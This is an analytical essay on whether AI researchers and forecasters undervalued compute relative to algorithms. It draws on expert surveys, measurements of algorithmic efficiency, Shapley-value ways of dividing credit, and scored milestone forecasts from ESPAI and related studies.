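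Suppose instead that training compute could eventually grow 10¹¹-fold, which would be enough by itself to produce AGI. Suppose also that within a decade, algorithms contribute a factor of 10⁷ while compute grows only 10³-fold. AGI then arrives long before compute alone would have produced it, and algorithms account for 70% of the progress, or 7 of the 10 orders of magnitude. A researcher who foresaw this would say that compute was sufficient and also that it mattered less than algorithms.

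Many doubters would object that these examples treat methods and compute as interchangeable. They would say that if a system cannot learn from experience after its training ends, a larger version won't be able to either. But answering "unlikely" doesn't require a position that strong. A respondent need only believe that current approaches, scaled as far as anyone will really scale them, will probably fall short of AGI. They might think that enough scale would close every gap, but that developers will run out of money, power or data first. AAAI's phrase allows that reading, whereas Michael and colleagues ruled it out by granting a century's worth of resources.

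Respondents who say scaling alone is "unlikely" to produce AGI may still expect AGI soon. For example, a respondent in 2025 might see a 20% chance that scaling alone produces AGI by 2040, and a further 50% chance that scaling combined with new ideas does. She should answer "unlikely", although she thinks AGI will probably arrive within 15 years and expects compute to contribute much of the progress. The published percentage groups her with respondents who answer "unlikely" because they think AGI is impossible.

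The 2022 and 2025 surveys are too different to show whether belief in scaling grew. Counting every AAAI respondent who did not answer "unlikely" as a believer would give 24%, compared with 17% in the earlier survey. But Michael and colleagues asked language specialists about every important problem in their field, while AAAI asked a broader community about AGI, and by 2025 "existing" techniques included three more years of new methods.

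### LEAP and the obstacles to AGI by 2040

A more informative question is what people think would enable or block AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked this about AGI by 2040 in the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) mentions the question in its summary of the wave but gives none of the answers, so it offers no ranking of compute against algorithms, data or anything else.

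To count as AGI, a commercial system has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. According to the summary, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, so the typical expert thought something would probably delay it beyond then. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

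The limit on cost gives compute a role that it didn't have in either of the earlier surveys. Suppose a system can do everything in the definition, but needs $300 of computation for work that a person does for $50. It costs six times as much as human labour, so it does not count as AGI. If hardware price-performance then doubles, the system costs only three times as much as human labour and qualifies without any new idea. A panelist who named compute as an obstacle could mean that developers won't be able to train a good enough model, or that they will train one and find it too expensive to run.

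The Forecasting Research Institute's question about dates asks panelists when *most of the panel* would agree that AGI exists, so an answer combines a view about technology with a guess about other people's judgment. The NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 were bad at such guesses, but LEAP's panelists are predicting how colleagues will react to evidence that everyone will be able to see by then. The framing has already caused one misunderstanding. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error in its reporting of an earlier question of this type, and the institute revised its account.

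According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists in LEAP's fourth wave forecast the construction of very large computing facilities and AI's effect on research and development, among other things. The construction forecasts bear on how fast people expect compute to grow, but not on how much progress they expect from it.

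*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of panelists' written explanations to find the mechanisms behind fast and slow forecasts. It also found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A single figure for expert opinion on a driver of progress would therefore hide a good deal of disagreement. Counting how often panelists mention compute would not reliably show how much weight they give it, since people often leave out what they take for granted.

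METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) compares particular drivers, but only on changes in their speed. Experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. When they imagined that AI systems had already beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts' stayed at about 20%. Both groups thought a large acceleration was unlikely in physical compute and most likely in post-training enhancements, which are improvements developers make to a model after its main training.

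Those answers do not imply a low opinion of compute. Developers have to wait for chips to be made and data centres to be built, and faster AI research does little to shorten the wait. A new training method, by contrast, can spread as fast as people can write the code. Physical compute could therefore go on contributing more to progress than anything else, even if its growth never sped up.

### What later progress can show

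AI has advanced a long way since AAAI published its survey. METR's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. When LEAP's eighth wave opened in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of three hours and six minutes.

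Results like this count against the headlines that used the phrase "dead end" and against TechSpot's claim that the performance of the best models had plateaued. They also weaken some arguments for doubt, such as the argument from poor long-term planning, at least for software. They are much weaker evidence against the answer respondents gave, because the developers who produced this progress kept changing their methods while they added compute.

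Some invented probabilities show how far a reasonable doubter should move. She starts with a 20% chance that scaling 2025's approaches will be enough. She thinks rapid progress over the next two years has a 90% chance of happening if she is wrong to doubt it, and a 60% chance if she is right, because companies will find new methods as well as buying chips. After she sees rapid progress, her probability should rise to

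$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.6}\approx 27\%$$

She still answers "unlikely". A larger shift would take evidence that separates the two possibilities, such as a system that used the methods of early 2025 and overcame its known weaknesses through size alone. No developer has a commercial reason to freeze its methods to run that experiment. Even AGI might not settle the question. If it came from models trained to reason, "unlikely" would have been wrong only for respondents who had counted such training as a current approach rather than a new idea.

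Respondents who named a missing ingredient made a claim that was easier to prove wrong. Half of the NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 expected explicit linguistic structure to be necessary for some important problems. This surprised Michael and colleagues, because the field had been moving towards networks with less and less built-in structure. Language models have since become far more capable without anyone giving them syntax trees or grammars. Supporters of the view can still point to unsolved problems, but fewer remain each year. Their answer is the closest in these surveys to the mistake that Sutton described.

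## Did researchers discount compute? Their ratings against measurements

Compute came first in some surveys of AI researchers and near the bottom in others, mainly because the survey teams asked different questions. The table groups the results by question instead of by date:

| Question | Survey | Sample | Place of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drove the past decade's progress? | CSET, 2022 | 533 US researchers | First of five |
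| How much less progress with dearer hardware? | ESPAI, 2016 | 352 conference authors | Tied for first of five, with algorithms |
| The same | ESPAI, 2022 | 738 conference authors | First of five |
| The same | ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 conference authors | First of five |
| What mattered to your own best project? | CSET, 2022 | 533 US researchers | Far behind talent, level with data |
| How much faster with unlimited compute? | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 conference attendees | Unranked; half expected at least double the pace |
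| What might contribute most to human-level AI? | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 theorists, AGI researchers and others | Fifth of 17 |
| Where will the next decade's main advances come from? | Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 language researchers | Below first, in one option with data |
| What will drive the next decade's progress? | CSET, 2022 | 533 US researchers | Fourth of five |
| Will scale solve any important language problem? | Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 language researchers | 17% agreed |
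| Will scaling current approaches produce AGI? | AAAI, 2025 | At most 475 AI researchers | 76% thought it unlikely |

Researchers ranked compute first or joint first whenever they looked back over the whole field. They usually ranked it lower when they looked ahead, and most disagreed that scale would be enough by itself. The date of a survey matters much less, since the mid-2022 surveys produced a first place, a fourth place and the 17%. Differences between samples can't explain the whole pattern either, because the same people gave compute both first and fourth place in CSET's survey. The 2018 survey fits the pattern least well, because its respondents were looking ahead and still expected a great deal from compute.

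Judging whether any of these answers undervalued compute requires measurements of how fast compute grew and how much that growth contributed to AI progress.

### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. It puts Moore's law at a factor of 32 per decade, or about 1.4 a year, which can serve as a proxy for growth in hardware price-performance. Dividing 4.1 by 1.4 leaves a factor of 2.9 a year for spending and anything else that lets developers use more chips or run them for longer.

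On a log scale, cheaper hardware then accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute. If compute doubles every five months, the faster rate in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, hardware's share drops to about a fifth. At 4.1-fold growth per year, training compute grows 1.3 million-fold in ten years. A developer whose largest run cost $10,000 at the start would pay about $420 million for its largest run at the end, even with falling hardware prices.

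The ESPAI hardware question removes very little of this growth. With prices falling by a factor of 5 instead of 20, a given budget buys a quarter as much calculation at the end of the period. If spending had followed its actual path, compute would still have grown about 340,000-fold. The fraction of the growth that remains, on a log scale, is

$$1-\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(1.34\times10^{6})}\approx 0.90$$

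In other words, the field would have ended the decade about a year behind. Someone who credited all progress to compute, and thought every doubling brought the same gain, should have answered 10%. The median answers were 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022. (The 2016 figure is harder to compare, because its decade began before the deep learning boom that these growth rates describe.)

The 46% that a believer in cheap hardware would give assumes fixed budgets, but budgets changed greatly. To lose half of the decade's growth in compute, labs would have had to end up with roughly a 1,200th of the compute they actually had. More expensive chips would have accounted for a factor of 4, so budgets would also have had to be about 290 times smaller. Some respondents may have believed that expensive chips would deter investors that much, but this seems implausible.

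Respondents rated hardware highly, but they could have done so without understanding compute well. A respondent who thought falling prices had supplied nearly all of the growth in compute would have answered close to 46% and missed the larger source of growth, which was increased spending. Neglect of spending, which is half of the compute neglect hypothesis, can therefore produce a high rating for hardware.

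### Why no split is unique

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider that compared hardware with algorithms directly. They used SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. They ran solvers from 2019 on computers from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so twenty years of better software helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

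That comparison covers what each improvement achieves alone. It doesn't show how to divide credit for the gains they produce only in combination, which can be most of the total when inputs multiply each other.

Erdil and Besiroglu point out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that when compute and algorithms both improve, the share of the gain credited to each depends on which is added first. In an invented example, a system scores 1 point, ten times the compute multiplies its score by 10, and a better algorithm multiplies it by 3. With both, the system scores 30, a gain of 29 points. If the compute comes first, it adds 9 points and the algorithm adds 20. If the algorithm comes first, it adds 2 points and the compute adds 27.

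They deal with this by using the Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games that averages an input's contribution over all possible orders. If $f(C,A)$ is performance with compute $C$ and algorithms $A$, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the start and the end, the credit for compute is

$$\tfrac12\big[f(C_1,A_0)-f(C_0,A_0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(C_1,A_1)-f(C_0,A_1)\big]$$

In the example this is the average of 9 and 27, or 18 of the 29 points. Taking logarithms gives yet another answer:

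| Way of dividing the 29 points | Compute | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Compute arrives first | 31% | 69% |
| Algorithm arrives first | 93% | 7% |
| Shapley value | 62% | 38% |
| Logarithms | 68% | 32% |

All four rows describe the same system, and measuring it further would not show which is right. Using logarithms makes the order irrelevant, because multiplied factors become sums. But it also treats a rise from 1 point to 3 as equal to a rise from 10 to 30, even though a developer whose customers pay by the point would earn ten times as much from the second. The choice depends on what one wants to know. The 93% is the relevant figure for what would have happened without the extra compute, since the algorithm would have been there anyway.

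### Measured shares up to 2023

Katja Grace, who now runs ESPAI, tried to make such a division in 2013. According to Hernandez and Brown, she estimated how much a doubling of hardware improves play in chess and Go, then credited software with all the improvement that Moore's law could not explain. Across these games and several other areas, such as physics simulation, she concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. She advised treating the figures as optimistic, because people tend to notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

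Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They also found that performance rose linearly only when computing power rose exponentially, which is the pattern forecasters assume when they count doublings. The paper appeared in June 2022, the month CSET sent most of its survey invitations, so it could have had little influence on the answers.

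Most of these are areas where machine learning arrived late or plays only a part. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 25–70% of the gains to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data. They judge algorithms and compute about equally important overall, with algorithms mattering more in the early years and compute more later. Hernandez and Brown had earlier found that by 2019 developers needed only 1/44 as much compute as in 2012 to match AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous that year.

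Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did the same for language models. They took 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula for loss, where lower is better:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}e^{-at}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}e^{-bt}$$

$N$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, $D$ is the amount of training text, $t$ is the year, and the other letters are constants to estimate. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so the two fractions represent the benefit of scale. The two exponentials represent algorithmic progress, because they make performance improve every year for a given $N$ and $D$.

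By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, that compounds to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while training compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth and algorithms for 42%.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also computed Shapley values for pairs of models, which give compute a larger share of the credit. Scaling accounts for 59% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, 81% from the 2012 network to GPT-3, and 95% from an early 2018 transformer to GPT-2 a year later. They summarise the range as 60–95%. The 58% and 81% figures cover much the same period and use the same underlying estimates, so they differ mostly because of how the credit is divided.

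The 22,000-fold estimate is open to doubt because no model in the data directly shows a gain that large, and because developers improved their algorithms while buying more chips, which makes the two effects hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could shrink the estimate about tenfold, which would raise compute's share to 64%.

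The categories also differ slightly from those in the surveys. The formula counts more text as scaling and better text as algorithmic progress, while CSET gave "more or better data" its own category. So some of the 47% who strongly agreed that data had driven progress were crediting things that these studies count as compute.

Even so, the measurements are evidence against the idea that researchers underrated compute's past role. Compute contributed about as much as algorithms to progress in image recognition, and more in language. CSET's respondents, whose most common field was computer vision, rated compute well ahead of algorithms. We can't tell whether they rated it far enough ahead, because the share of respondents who strongly agreed can't be converted into a share of progress.

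ESPAI's respondents may even have overrated cheap hardware. Nine years of Moore's law gives a factor of about 23. That attributes 13% of the growth from 2014 to 2023 to cheaper chips, 45% to other growth in training compute and 42% to algorithms. On those figures, cheaper chips contributed about a third as much as algorithms, yet respondents ranked the two equally in 2016 and ranked hardware higher in 2022 and 2023. If researchers overlooked anything about the past, it was most likely the growth of training budgets, which no survey asked about separately.

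### Algorithms that need scale

All of these divisions treat algorithmic progress as a single multiplier with the same value for everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT-led paper, tested this by looking for the innovations that made up the 22,000-fold gain. The researchers took a small transformer, the kind of network used in nearly all current language models, removed its refinements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most refinements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten.

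The team then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced, over a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale: it needed about an eighth of the compute to reach an easy target, but only a 29th to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute used in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training text, which also matters more at large scale, multiplies that gain by 3.7. The team could account for a total gain of 3,360 times, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a log scale.

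At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny run by current standards, the same innovations give only about a 20-fold gain. Moore's law delivers more than that in a decade, so a developer who stayed at that scale would have gained more from waiting for cheaper chips than from ten years of research.

This means the split of credit again depends on which change comes first, even after taking logarithms. Suppose that compute grew a millionfold, from about 10¹⁶ operations to 10²². If the growth in compute comes first, it contributes a factor of 1,000,000 and the algorithms contribute 3,360, so compute gets 63% of the credit. If the algorithms come first, they contribute a factor of 20. The later growth in compute makes them 168 times more effective, and compute gets the credit for that gain too, which raises its share to 86%.

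These numbers are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope produces a large error in the result. The team varied the difference in slope by 25% either way, and the two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, which hardly anyone has attempted at scale.

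Because the gains from some algorithms depend on scale, algorithms can also appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows as compute increases. In the team's projection, a series of models that share one modern design and differ only in training compute shows algorithmic progress of 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but none when measured against an ordinary transformer.

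The same ambiguity can arise within a single year. Davidson imagines a company that trains its best model on 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and on 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, however, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. Algorithms account for 52% of the tenfold gain in effective compute by the first calculation and 40% by the second, so the choice of calculation determines whether algorithms or added compute contributed more.

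### Have algorithms taken the lead since 2022?

CSET's respondents expected algorithms to contribute more to AI progress than compute would over the following decade. More than half of that decade remains, but recent estimates are mostly consistent with their prediction.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a common scale of capability, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This lets them compare models that never took the same test. They then related capability $C$ to training compute $F$:

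$$C = k\ln F + b$$

The constant $k$ is how much a model gains from scale alone, and $b$ is the quality of its algorithms. The estimate of $k$, 0.168, is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models in a family use the same methods but differ in size. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, every year.

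With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a sixfold annual gain gives algorithms 56% of the credit on a log scale. But the annual gain could be anywhere from 1, meaning no progress, to 50, depending on which Llama family $k$ comes from. Algorithms' share of the credit could therefore be anywhere from zero to 73%. The method also assumes that gains are the same at every scale, which Ho, Denain and colleagues had too little data to check.

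Other methods give different results. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 16 to 60× per year for 2023 to 2025. It tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a level of capability that another model had already reached. This measure depends heavily on the starting points. If a company reached a level mainly by using a lot of compute, as many people think xAI did with Grok 3, the next company to reach it will seem hugely more efficient.

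In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the initial training.

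Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put the compute of frontier models at about 10²⁵ operations in early 2024. Growth of 4.1-fold a year would have taken that past 3 × 10²⁶ by the autumn of 2026, at least three times what most of the new Claude models used. A reply to backslashN suggests that Anthropic's largest models were exceptions and used more. Kaplan's figures therefore show that a company can advance the frontier with less compute than outsiders assumed, but not that the largest training runs have stopped growing. They also mean that the usual growth rates are based partly on guesses.

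Kaplan's data also show clear progress after the initial training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. A study based on loss (error in predicting text), like the one that produced the 22,000 figure, would have recorded almost no progress between them.

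Better methods account for only part of that, because reinforcement learning also takes compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth ten times the initial training compute, though these models use much more computation per answer. Studies that count only training compute attribute the whole tenfold gain to algorithms.

Then there is the compute that goes into finding better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress depends on research labour $L$ and research compute $E$:

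$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}E^{0.45}$$

When the exponents add up to one, economists commonly treat each input's exponent as its share of the credit. Compute would then get 45% of the credit for better algorithms. If larger training runs account for 44% of recent progress and algorithms for 56%, compute's total share is 44% plus 45% of 56%, or 69%. If research compute is the only bottleneck, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the total is 100%.

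The same measurements can therefore support crediting compute with less than half of the progress, about two thirds of it, or all of it. Kaplan seems to see no conflict in giving algorithms the larger role and, in the same statement, calling compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if a growing share of compute's contribution to progress comes from experiments that never become products.

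CSET's respondents did rate compute lower for future progress. Whether they were wrong to do so depends on what they meant by "more compute", which CSET's wording leaves open. Those who meant larger training runs have a good case so far. Those who meant all the compute that AI companies use probably underrated it, because better algorithms depend heavily on experiments, which also use compute. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks progress may speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

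### Growth that the ratings leave out

The last way to discount compute is to expect too little growth in it, which the ratings don't measure. Yet expected growth can decide where compute ranks. At 4.1-fold growth a year, compute doubles about 20 times in a decade. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, algorithms contribute the equivalent of another 15 doublings, leaving compute with 57% of the total. A researcher in 2022 who accepted this calculation but expected tight budgets to hold compute to 10 doublings in the next decade would put compute's share at 40% and rank algorithms first, without valuing each doubling of compute any less.

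Her answers would match CSET's results. Only the 2018 survey asked whether compute would keep growing, and it asked different people in a different year.

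## Did those who gave compute more weight forecast better?

If forecasters underestimated AI because they gave compute too little weight, those who gave it more weight should have forecast better. ESPAI asked the same researchers to rate hardware and to forecast when AI would reach specific milestones, so its data could be used to test this. None of the main published analyses of the survey includes the comparison, and the other evidence is indirect.

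### What a proper test would need

A direct test requires asking people how much compute matters, having the same people forecast dates for milestones, and scoring the forecasts once those dates have passed. If the compute neglect hypothesis is right, people who gave compute little weight should have made larger errors, mostly by giving dates that were too late.

A survey would have to measure separately how much forecasters think compute matters and how fast they expect it to grow. It could do this with conditional questions. Suppose a forecaster expects a test score of 50 in five years if training compute grows tenfold, and 70 if it grows a thousandfold. She thinks each extra factor of ten adds ten points. The survey could then ask her how much she expects compute to grow.

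The test would also have to distinguish insight from optimism. When AI advances faster than most people expect, everyone who gave early dates looks accurate, whatever their reasons. People who rate hardware highly may just be enthusiastic about technology, in which case their dates would be too early for the tasks that turned out to be hard. It would be stronger evidence of insight if they had also predicted which tasks AI would master first.

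When compute grows at a steady rate, a forecaster can capture its effect by extending a line through past test scores, without thinking about compute. Thinking about compute should help most when its growth speeds up or slows down.

### What the ESPAI data could show

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the main results of the 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They noted that many of the survey's milestones were expected within a decade and would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts".

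The later analyses discussed here do not combine that evidence with the hardware ratings, though someone may have done so elsewhere. AI Impacts published correlations for the sensitivity question in December 2016, before anyone could have scored the forecasts. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 forecasts by region, seniority and number of citations, but not by hardware rating. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), but looked only at how to turn each person's answers about timing into a curve of probability over time and how to combine the curves.

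The 2016 data could support only a crude test of whether respondents who gave compute more weight forecast better. Sixty-four people answered the hardware part of the sensitivity question, and each saw at most four of the 32 milestones, which gives about eight of these respondents per milestone (64 × 4 ÷ 32).

Those eight were also split between two question formats. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The answers differed between formats, though they should have matched. The median respondent gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance within ten years in the first format, but only 16 in the second. Pooled results would therefore partly reflect which format each person received, and analyzing the formats separately leaves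 about four hardware raters per milestone.

A standard approximation gives the smallest correlation that a study of $n$ people has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level:

$$r_{\min}\approx\tanh\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

| Comparison | Hardware raters | Smallest detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, one milestone, one format | about 4 | 0.99 |
| 2016, one milestone, both formats | about 8 | 0.85 |
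| 2016, all milestones, one format | about 32 | 0.48 |
| 2016, all milestones, both formats | 64 | 0.34 |
| 2023, all tasks, both formats | perhaps 500 | 0.12 |

The fourth row is the most that the 2016 data can support. An analyst could compare each person who rated hardware with everyone who forecast the same milestone in the same format, to account for some milestones being harder to predict. A correlation of 0.34, which would be large for a single survey answer, would then mean that about 61% of the people who gave hardware above-average ratings were above-average forecasters, compared with 39% of the rest.

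To be detected, the true relationship would have to be stronger still, because both measurements are noisy. A hardware rating is one number, which some respondents may have given backwards, and an accuracy score based on four forecasts depends heavily on luck. Noise multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where 1 is a perfect measurement and 0 is pure noise. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.6 and the accuracy scores 0.4 (both figures are invented), the observed correlation would be about half the true one. The 2016 data would then reliably detect only a true correlation of about 0.7 or higher, so a null result would be very weak evidence about compute neglect.

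Even if respondents who gave compute more weight had forecast better, it would be hard to tell why. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. If the two groups also rated hardware differently, a link between ratings and accuracy might only reflect where people had studied, and 64 people are too few to check this.

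The 2023 survey collected about 250 forecasts for each of its 39 tasks, compared with 24 to 52 per milestone in 2016. In 2016, 18% of respondents rated hardware. If the same share did so in 2023, that would be about 500 people, enough to detect an observed correlation of 0.12, which corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.25 under the invented reliabilities above. Anyone could run this test on the public data if the files keep each person's answers together.

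It is early to score those forecasts, however. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years were asked about 2033 at the earliest. Those who gave years for fixed probabilities can be scored sooner, since several tasks, including building a website that handles payments, had an expected date of 2028 or before. The respondents had already seen ChatGPT, so even if attention to compute helped them, that would not show that neglecting it had misled people in the 2010s.

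A more serious limitation of both waves is that the rating leaves out growth in spending. A researcher could give hardware a low rating because she knew that budgets mattered more, and then forecast well for the reason the hypothesis proposes. In the analysis, her answers would still count as evidence against the hypothesis.

### How the milestone forecasts fared

Analysts have scored the ESPAI forecasts for respondents as a group. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked the 32 milestones in February 2023, using the median answers from respondents who gave the years by which milestones would reach fixed probabilities. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of trying, so Levermore allowed a year's delay and used the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. These implied that AI would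 meet about nine milestones, and Levermore judged that it had met ten.

That close match is uncertain because it takes judgment to decide whether AI has met a milestone such as "provide phone banking services as well as human operators." Levermore's 90% confidence interval for the number of milestones met ran from 7 to 15. The experts were slightly too optimistic if the true number was 7, but they badly underestimated progress if it was 15.

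Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ given to each event and the outcome $o_i$, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19. If they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long, they would have scored about 0.27 either way. Levermore took this as mild evidence that the experts had the overall pace about right.

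A tougher comparison is with someone who knew that ten of the 32 milestones would be met but not which ones. Giving each a 31% chance would have scored 0.21. The experts had only a small advantage over this, and a later revision of two verdicts moved their score to 0.21. Levermore's rounding worked against the experts, though. When a forecast fell between two of the survey's probabilities, Levermore usually used the lower one, so a 40% forecast could count as 10%.

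The blogger Scott Alexander graded the same milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly* and at first reached a similar conclusion. The median forecasts from 2016 were too early six times and too late six times. The outcome fell outside the experts' 90% range only once, when AI failed to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

Alexander then looked at the 2022 wave, which had asked about the same 32 milestones. These are the nine that Alexander counted as met when grading that wave, with the year in which each group thought AI would have an even chance of managing them:

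| Milestone | Met | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020.5 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python algorithms | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2022 | 2021 | 2026.5 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
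| Answer questions with no agreed answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

On average, the 2016 forecasts for these tasks were 1.6 years too late, and the 2022 forecasts were 5.7 years too late. The table leaves out tasks that AI had not yet managed, so it omits most of the forecasts that were too early. AI had already met some of these milestones when the 2022 group answered, which could have confused people. But Alexander found that the forecasts were also too late for five milestones that AI first met through ChatGPT, about three months after the survey closed. The experts had expected those to take between four and ten years.

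Alexander's explanation is that respondents tend to choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten, regardless of when they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, forecast dates moved later by a median of three years. This is halfway between no change, if respondents had kept their original dates, and six years, if they had repeated the same number of years.

If Alexander is right, the 2016 group may have done well mainly because the usual distance into the future happened to suit the years that followed. Their success would then be weak evidence that they understood compute. It also depends on how the question was asked. The people whose forecasts Levermore scored gave AI an even chance of writing a good school essay within seven years, by 2023. Those asked about fixed years gave it only a 25% chance within ten. The median probabilities from the fixed-year group add up to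 about 13 milestones by mid-2026, but Alexander, grading the 2016 forecasts, already counted 11 as met by 2023.

Between these two waves, the median hardware rating in the sensitivity question rose from 50% to 60%, but the forecasts for most of these tasks got worse, which is the opposite of what compute neglect predicts. This is very weak evidence, because it compares only two groups and chance could explain the change in the ratings. The 2022 group also did better on some tasks. It expected AI to match the top students in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, by 2027, while the 2016 group had said 2051. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025, so the earlier date looks much more realistic.

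### Compute forecasts in the 2022 tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has a big advantage over ESPAI because its participants forecast the growth of compute as well as AI progress. Between June and October, 80 superforecasters and 89 subject experts predicted the lowest price of a given amount of computing speed on widely used chips, the most anyone would spend on compute for a single AI experiment, and how much more efficiently developers would be able to train an image-recognition system than in 2012. Together, these questions cover all the parts of effective compute.

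In a joint article with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar compared the tournament's forecasts with the assumptions in Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report. The tournament's forecasts for 2024 differed substantially from Cotra's for 2025. Hadshar also checked both against Epoch AI's estimates of how much computation a dollar bought and how much the most expensive training run had cost. By those estimates, some of the tournament's forecasts were already wrong in 2023, even though they were made two years after Cotra's and were for an earlier date.

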